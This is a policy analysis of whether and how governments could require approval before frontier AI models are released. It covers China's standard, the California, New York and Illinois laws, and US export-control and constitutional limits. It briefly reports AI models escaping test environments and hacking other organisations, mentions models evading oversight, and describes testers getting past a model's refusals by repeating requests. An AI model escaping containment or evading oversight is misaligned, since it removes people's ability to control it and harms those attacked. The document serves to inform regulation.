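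The legal force of these figures varies. The 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on data sources are in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is only recommended, according to the vendor listing *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), but a company that wants its filing accepted probably can't treat it as optional. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the text, is unsure how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

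#### Content or capability?

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve concern commercial violations and the rights of other people, such as copyright, trade secrets, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

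None of the 31 entries measures what a model can do at its most dangerous. The nearest are the promotion of terrorism, the endangering of national security and harm to another person's health, and a question about making a pathogen could be filed under any of them. But the test would record only whether the answer contained forbidden material, not how much the model could help a competent user who kept trying, which is what elicitation is for. The standard also does not test whether the model can break into a computer network. It requires checks for hidden backdoors and regular security audits, but these protect the service from attackers and do not measure the model's own ability to carry out attacks.

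The scoring would also be a poor fit for rare, catastrophic risks. The question bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism and 20 on harm to health. If a provider writes the minimum and testers draw 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, about 25 will concern terrorism and about ten health. A model could answer all of these badly and lose only 3.5 percentage points, when it may fail 10%. The separate refusal test is stricter and covers terrorism, but it only has to cover the political and discrimination categories. An average makes some sense for offensive or discriminatory language, but much less for instructions that could kill thousands of people if the model gave them once.

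Some features of the standard are still worth copying. Testers judge the model's original output before any filtering, so a provider can't pass by attaching a good filter to a badly behaved model. The test of questions the model should answer includes China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The pass marks are also public, so a Chinese developer can read them before training a model, while an American company is not guaranteed to learn the classified threshold under the June order.

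The procedure is much less open in other ways. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the model filing and require no published reasons when an application fails. They also exempt companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could run its most capable model in-house indefinitely without filing anything.

### The American states

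California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois modelled their laws on it. SB 53 applies to developers whose models exceed a compute threshold and places extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers intended uses and restrictions and, for large developers, summarises the risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. Companies that already include this information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies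 a launch, do not have to write anything further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The company largely decides how good its assessment has to be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. But the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy, and a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. The state's Attorney General can then seek up to $1 million per violation. California thus makes a company's published commitments legally binding, but a company can limit its duties by committing to little.

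California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of information that the public does not. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, and the office publishes only an anonymised annual summary. The office could learn of a dangerous model months before launch, but SB 53 gives it no power to block its release.

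#### SB 53 in practice

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Technology moves so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, but waiting may leave people exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies check the claims.

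After a year, checking seems to be the weaker part of the law. Singer and his co-writers say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also consider some basic questions unresolved, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Two of them know the system firsthand, as one now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which has to file with that office.

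The report describes SB 53 as a first step that should not be the last. That is a fair defence against the complaint that the law is a poor check before release, since its drafters were not trying to create one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) raises the more practical problem that SB 53 gives nobody the legal authority to act quickly if a report reveals an imminent catastrophe. The advocacy group wants any federal version to include that authority.

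#### Auditors before audits

In September 2026 California added two laws on who may check AI companies. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, and section 8898.4, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

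AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law after that. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and their reports must disclose gaps in their evidence or access. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry only after giving written reasons and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Auditors in California will therefore have more explicit procedural protection than Anthropic had in June.

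SB 53 itself does not require audits, so frontier developers do not yet need the registry. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, calls the laws a first step towards audit requirements (MLex, 2026).

#### New York's abandoned ban

New York came closer to regulating the release itself. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the National Law Review, the act defined this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as chemical or biological weapons.

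The ban never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul had made her approval conditional on amendments, and that the version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and a duty to commission yearly audits. The final law largely follows California's model, with a faster deadline for incident reports and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to administer it. Even the original ban would not have required state approval before release, because the developer would have judged the risk and the state would have had to go to court if it disagreed. But it would have made an unsafe release unlawful in itself. Under the final text, a developer that publishes accurate documents and follows its framework can release a model that many experts would consider unreasonably dangerous.

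#### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. As in California, developers may publish the transparency report on launch day. Large developers must publish a framework from 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The framework must include the company's own "deployment review and approval procedures". Under the Senate text in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, it must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

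The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit. This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' expertise and financial conflicts of interest. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

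| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (framework duty from 2028) |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None required | None required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
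| Official power to refuse a release | None | None | None |

The penalties are small next to Europe's. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about half an hour.

### What each law lacks as a gate

Heron, the invented model with strong hacking skills and a weak classifier, shows where each law falls short. We assume that Larkfield, Heron's developer, is large enough for all of these laws to apply.

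In the EU, Larkfield would notify the Commission, decide for itself that the risk was acceptable, and launch the chatbot without needing a decision from any EU official. The AI Office might find the weak classifier in the Model Report and could then investigate and press for a fix or a withdrawal.

China's regulator could keep the chatbot off the market, but it would have no threshold for hacking ability and might never learn how well Heron could hack. It could reject Heron over its answers on Chinese history, then allow it once those answers improved, even if its hacking ability hadn't changed. Larkfield might not need to file anything for the version for vetted security firms if it never offered that version to the public.

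California would get a public summary of Larkfield's risk assessment on launch day, but the state has no evaluator to check the figures and no official who could stop the release. The Attorney General could sue Larkfield for releasing the model without a working classifier if the company's framework had promised one, but the case would be much harder if the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards".

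New York could have argued under its original law that releasing Heron was unreasonable. Its Attorney General will now have to find a missing report, a false statement or a similar breach. In Illinois, an auditor would eventually examine whether Larkfield had kept to its framework. But the audit date doesn't depend on the release date, so the chatbot could be public for most of a year before any independent review.

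## What legal authority would a gate need?

In the United States, an executive order can't create a binding licensing requirement by itself. It is an instruction to officials, and it binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president power over what the company does. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who ordered AI developers to wait for approval would have to identify the law that authorizes the order.

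Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by making its review voluntary, but the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks voluntary terms of this kind could become a standard that companies feel they have to meet. But a developer that ignored the standard would still not be breaking the law.

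Courts have recently blocked executive orders aimed at named organisations. Four law firms sued over 2025 orders that described them as risks, and trial courts ruled for the firms. The government's appeals were still pending when Mealey's reported on the *D.C. Circuit* cases in March 2026. Those orders punished lawyers and did not concern product safety, so the rulings are only a rough guide to how a court would treat an AI order.

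### What Congress would have to delegate

A statute creating a gate would have to make it unlawful to deploy a covered model without a determination, and give a named authority the power to refuse approval. Courts want clear language when Congress grants a power this broad, so Congress should also say whether the statute covers hosted services, internal use and releases to Americans.

The statute also needs a standard for refusing approval. The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has accepted principles as loose as "the public interest". A vague standard might therefore survive in court, but it would be a poor choice because it would give judges almost no basis for reviewing a refusal. Congress can leave test scores and methods to the agency, since these will change faster than it can amend a law.

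### Export control, step by step

In June the government used its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on one section of the Act and one of the regulations.

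The section of the Act on emerging technologies essential to national security, 4817(b)(1) in the U.S. Code, works in two stages. First, an interagency process identifies the technologies. It must include a notice and comment period, and must consider how far other countries have developed the technologies and how controls would affect their development in the United States. Commerce then sets the controls, and may start with interim ones, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

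That wording fits Lutnick's letter well, but interim controls apply only to technology identified in the first stage, and the head of BIS told Congress that the June action had not gone through interagency review. Four House members asked Lutnick, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, on what basis he claimed the authority to bypass that process. This part of the government's case looks weak unless an earlier review had identified models like Fable 5.

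The regulation, section 744.22(b), allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. The company gets no hearing first, and the requirement can apply immediately.

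According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions have often followed. The June letter was much broader, cutting off even users such as an accountant in Norway under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

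Under section 744.22, BIS reviews licence applications "with a presumption of denial", so a formal application would have been unlikely to succeed. Anthropic negotiated instead. Lutnick restored access for some partners on 26 June through a second letter, in which he reserved the right to change the requirements again if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

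The order could reach people inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or people with protected status, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains, so it mostly affects people such as students and employees on temporary visas. At Anthropic, they could include engineers the company needed to fix the jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could also apply to the company's customers, for instance if their internal software passes a foreign employee's prompt to a controlled model.

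Section 4821, *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024), exempts most decisions under the Act from the general federal rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Commerce therefore doesn't have to publish a draft under those rules, and a company can't bring the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. The separate comment period in section 4817 still applies because it is part of the export statute itself.

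Secrecy and speed make sense when BIS wants to stop a shipment of chips, because a public comment period would warn the buyer. They are much harder to defend when the product is already on public sale. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

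A company can still argue in court that an official went beyond the statute or the Constitution. Anthropic chose not to sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, did so on 23 June. Legion claimed, among other things, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that point.

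### Is access to a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model stays on its servers and only the answer crosses the border. Whether the Commerce Department had any power over ordinary users depends on whether this counts as an export.

The case against treating model access as an export starts with the definition of "release". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' entry for *Release*, a person releases technology or source code by letting a foreigner inspect an item in a way that reveals it, or by exchanging it with a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. It also notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct source code from it.

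BIS has treated cloud software in much the same way. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) considered an online store whose customers run programs on a server without downloading them. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) read the opinion as confirming that such access does not export the software to the user. Mayer Brown counts three BIS opinions along these lines, all still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the controls already covered it. Courts give limited weight to a later Congress's view of an older law, so the opinions are better evidence than the bill that existing controls do not cover remote access.

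The government's side has two main arguments. One is that distillation moves some of a model's ability abroad even though the weights do not move. In distillation, a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that BIS has said "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

The other argument, from Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), concerns the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattack. If the model explains to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation may be an export. This argument is stronger, but it supports a control on dangerous answers, and most of Fable's answers were presumably harmless. Rozenshtein notes that to justify cutting off all foreign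 access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

Even if a court accepted the government's reading, export control would make a poor gate because it doesn't cover releases to American citizens. According to Mondaq, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data. A future order might therefore leave a dangerous model on sale to anyone who could prove American citizenship.

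Commerce could at least make its controls more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control in a category it keeps for newly controlled items and specify the technical parameters that cause concern. Developers would then know which models were affected before they received a letter.

### Substitutes for a statute

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.

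That precedent supports a duty to report, but not a power to refuse. Government lawyers could argue that "allocating" a model includes keeping it from the public. But the president may use the allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace only if he finds, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Computing power may be scarce, but a finished model can serve as many customers as there are servers to run it. The Act was written to share out short supplies, so it is poorly suited to a product that the government wants fewer people to have.

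The government can also put pressure on developers through procurement, by refusing to buy from them or attaching terms to what it buys, and it has tried both. Mondaq describes the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic and proposed contract terms that would let agencies use the AI they buy as they like. Such terms can also shape the market outside government, and Ropes & Gray cites California's certification rules for state vendors as an example.

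A developer with no government customers can ignore procurement terms. If officials used contracts to control what a company released to everyone else, the company could argue that they were imposing a requirement they had no power to impose directly. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition on similar grounds, because it controlled what health organisations said outside the programme the government was funding.

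### Is stopping a release a prior restraint?

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the First Amendment. A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech before it takes place, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security. A gate would also forbid a release before it takes place, so its constitutionality would depend heavily on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

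The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him 2–1. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection from it. The panel added that it was not treating all software as expressive.

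That ruling no longer binds anyone. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, the larger panel never decided the question, and a trial judge dismissed the remaining claims in 2003. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without striking down the export rules.

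*Bernstein* is most useful to developers who publish open weights, since they too are publishing a file for others to study. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer can read source code and follow its author's reasoning. Courts have also allowed limits on what code does when someone runs it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. Export law is also a weak tool here, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

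For a hosted service, the government has a better argument: it is regulating the operation of a machine, and the company remains free to publish papers about how the machine works. The developer would reply that it made expressive choices when it trained the model, and users would claim a right to receive the model's answers. A gate based on hacking ability would have a reasonable chance of surviving these claims, because the reason for refusal would be unrelated to anyone's opinions.

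Restrictions on a model's answers raise the most direct free-speech problem, especially if officials impose them because they object to a viewpoint. But courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In a 2025 case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that they were.

Legion also raised a statutory version of the argument. The law behind most American sanctions bars the government from restricting trade in "informational materials", which Legion said include Fable's output. The Harvard essay treats export controls as free of this limit. But section 4817(b)(4), which applies to controls under the provision Lutnick cited, bars Commerce from controlling technology covered by the sanctions law's exceptions. Legion's argument may therefore be stronger than the essay suggests.

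### Would a veto give officials power over what models say?

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, objects to any release veto on political grounds. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, he argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. Officials might first ask for guardrails against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask the company to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy. Loesel would rather keep testing voluntary, through CAISI.

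The events of June give him some support. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In his letter of 26 June, he also mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on future standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but he did not explain what Anthropic had promised. There is no public evidence that officials asked for changes to the model's opinions, but both statements are so vague that it is hard for outsiders to rule this out.

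Published criteria are a partial answer, because they let developers know what officials want but don't limit what officials may demand. China, which Loesel uses as his warning, publishes its criteria, and they require chatbots to respect "socialist core values". An American statute would have to contain a closed list of dangerous capabilities and forbid officials to refuse approval on any other ground, including the political views a model expresses. China is also weaker evidence of a slippery slope than Loesel implies, since its 2023 rules for generative AI required those values from the start.

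Judicial review would help a developer that received an unlawful refusal in writing. A developer could also sue over informal pressure if it had evidence, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use regulatory threats to punish or suppress speech. But few developers would want to sue, since a company that is losing sales every day and will need the same officials' approval for its next model has good reason to accept a private request.

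Voluntary testing doesn't remove this pressure either, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6. A gate would make it routine, as Loesel fears, because every covered model would have to pass through the gate. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring officials to record every request they make to a developer during a review, and by voiding any condition that isn't in the written determination.

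## Which models and releases should have to pass?

A statute that lets an authority refuse a model must also specify which models need approval. De Mooy proposes a good test for such a rule: a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Lawmakers can choose from four main triggers for review, only two of which pass that test easily.

| Trigger | Can a developer predict coverage before training ends? | What it misses |
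|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned size of the model and its data | Efficient and distilled models |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes, from the company's accounts | Dangerous models from small firms |
| Public capability screen | Partly, by testing unfinished versions | Abilities that appear late or that the screen does not measure |
| Classified benchmark | Only if officials tell it | Anything outside the secret tests |

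Revenue is the easiest criterion to check. California's SB 53 spares smaller firms by reserving most of its duties for companies that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But a well-funded start-up may have no revenue, however capable its model is. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would partly close this gap by also covering companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Company size is a poor reason to exempt a model from approval, because a misused model does the same damage whoever trained it. Free testing would help small developers without exempting dangerous models.

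A classified benchmark gives developers the least notice, because they can find out whether a model is covered only by asking officials. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the designation under Executive Order 14409, although the rest of the arrangement is voluntary.

A public capability screen would consist of published tasks and a published score above which a model is covered. Developers could run it on unfinished versions to get some warning, but they would still face surprises because ability can rise suddenly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that in April 2026 two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill the institute had ever measured. A developer that extrapolated from its previous model could have guessed wrong.

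### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, usually words or parts of words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In training, each token takes about two operations per active parameter to process and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, or six in total. Training a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ used in American laws.

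The European Commission (2025) also describes a hardware-based estimate in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes about 17 days. An official could compare that figure with the company's cloud invoices.

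Outsiders have a harder time calculating training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, also estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the Chinese model GLM-4. The developer had disclosed the ten trillion tokens, but the figure of 200 billion parameters was a guess. With 150 billion, the total would be 9 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53's criteria for revising its definitions include whether a developer can tell that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify this.

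### How later training and cheaper methods weaken the line

After the main training run, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. SB 53 also counts the computing operations used in this stage. A model that finished its main run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the American threshold if reinforcement learning added 1.2 × 10²⁵. To keep coverage predictable, a law should base it on the planned total and require developers to give notice when the plan changes.

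Reinforcement learning can also change a model a great deal while adding little to its total training compute. If it added a tenth to the total in the example, the new figure would be 1.32 × 10²⁵, still far below 10²⁶, but the model might have learned to carry out long cyberattacks by itself.

Distillation creates a bigger gap because the formula leaves out the work that went into the teacher, the model that wrote the training text. Suppose a developer trains a small model, with 2 × 10¹⁰ active parameters, on 5 × 10¹² tokens written by the model in the example. The formula gives 6 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of what the larger model needed. A law could add the teacher's operations, but a company that distils a rival's model without permission usually won't know that number.

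Developers also need less compute over time to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates beside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126. Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scores 148. The European compute line would cover GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5. The American line may have the same problem. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, which scores 150, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which scores 147, so the line would cover only Grok 4. Epoch labels both of these compute estimates speculative, and the scores also have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.5's true score could be anywhere from 145 to 155, so if the law set a capability line at 150, its developer would be unsure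 even after training whether the model was covered.

De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and these figures support her view. A reasonable rule would cover every model whose planned compute exceeds 10²⁵, then quickly exempt those that score far below the published capability levels. The authority could also cover a smaller model that scored well on the public screen, but only by written notice before launch. Small developers would be slightly less certain whether the rule covered their models, but they could reduce that uncertainty by running the screen themselves.

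National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross objects to any such regime because, he said, regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The compute threshold has not gone out of date that quickly. Kimi K2.5 came nearly three years after GPT-4. That is fast for a legislature, but an agency that reviews its criteria every year, as Anthropic recommends, could keep up.

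### When does a changed model count as new?

Developers keep altering models after launch, but EU guidelines deal mainly with changes by other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it makes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 27*).

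The EU treats the original developer differently. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that any further training by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. That works in the EU because developers must keep assessing risk after launch. Under pre-deployment approval, it would be a serious loophole, because a developer could get a weak model approved and then keep training it.

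Compute alone is a bad guide here too. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's refusals, and connecting a model to new software takes no training at all. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "post-training modification" more usefully. According to the California State Assembly's summary, the term included fine-tuning, access to tools or data, removal of safeguards and combination with other software. Anthropic's proposal is based on results instead. It would require a new system card when a model is "materially more capable" than its predecessors in a listed risk category, or when its safeguards are materially weaker than those on a comparable earlier model.

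A gate could combine these ideas in one test, treating a changed model as new if the change could invalidate a finding the authority relied on when it admitted the model. The developer would need another determination if a retest showed that the model had crossed a further capability threshold, if the developer weakened a safeguard named in the existing determination, or if the developer wanted to release the model in a form the authority had not considered. Further training that used more than a third of the original compute would automatically make the model new. Compute from successive rounds of training would be added together, so a developer couldn't avoid this rule by splitting one large change into several small ones.

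For Heron, the invented model, the test would work like this:

- **Fine-tuning.** Larkfield, its developer, could train Heron on polite customer emails and simply log the change. Training it on thousands of working exploits would require a retest for hacking.
- **New tools.** A version that can run commands on a computer needs a retest if the authority admitted one that could only write text, because it can now carry out an attack that it could previously only describe.
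- **Longer context.** Context is the amount of text a model can consider at once. If Heron can suddenly read a whole codebase, it may find flaws that it used to miss, so Larkfield should repeat the hacking tests at the new length.
- **Removed safeguards.** Switching off the classifier requires a new determination even though Heron's parameters stay the same.
- **Several agents.** Copies of Heron that divide up a task and share notes may succeed where one copy fails. The evaluator should test the largest system Larkfield plans to sell, and the determination should state that size as a limit.

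Most updates would need only a short, fixed set of retests, which Larkfield could run itself, filing the results on the day of release. Otherwise, an authority would soon be reviewing even trivial corrections. Customers who build their own systems from Heron are harder to cover. The EU applies the full set of systemic-risk duties, including notification, to anyone who significantly modifies a systemic-risk model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

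### Models that stay inside the company

A model can cause harm before any customer has it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. The June order's 30-day period would not necessarily have preceded these incidents, because it is tied to release to trusted partners. SB 53 does apply to internal use, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But the state receives only summaries, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer may propose its own reasonable schedule for submitting them.

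The law can't require approval before anyone runs a model, because then nobody could test it. It should therefore separate testing from use in the company's own work. To test a model, the developer would follow published containment rules, such as no open internet connection, and notify the authority beforehand. The developer would need approval before giving a covered model broad access to company systems or letting the model do research with little supervision. This review would be narrower than the one for a public launch and would focus on theft, escape and sabotage.

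The drawback of reviewing internal models is that officials would be looking inside a company's research programme, where secrets are most valuable and delays most expensive. Anthropic proposes a lighter requirement, under which companies would publish risk reports every six months that include any internal model "substantially riskier" than those on sale. Those reports could come too late, because a model could escape in its first week of testing.

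### Open weights

The authority can only block an open-weights model before its release, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. The model's own refusals offer little protection. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. An evaluator should therefore test an open model with its safeguards removed and after some hostile fine-tuning, because users will be able to make both changes.

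Open-weight models also have benefits. Users can run them privately, and no company or government can switch them off. AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

One compromise is to release models in stages. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights later that month, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. An approval procedure could use such an interval for testing, whereas AISI planned to wait for the weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish open models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk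 evaluation, in return for some protection from antitrust law.

Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that Washington's voluntary framework leaves out open models, but that they could face review later if their abilities advance enough. That may be too late for models already released, because nobody can recall them.

### Do foreign and open models make a gate pointless?

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that limiting access to closed models no longer keeps hacking skills from criminals. An American approval requirement mostly inconveniences Americans if anyone can download a comparable model from China.

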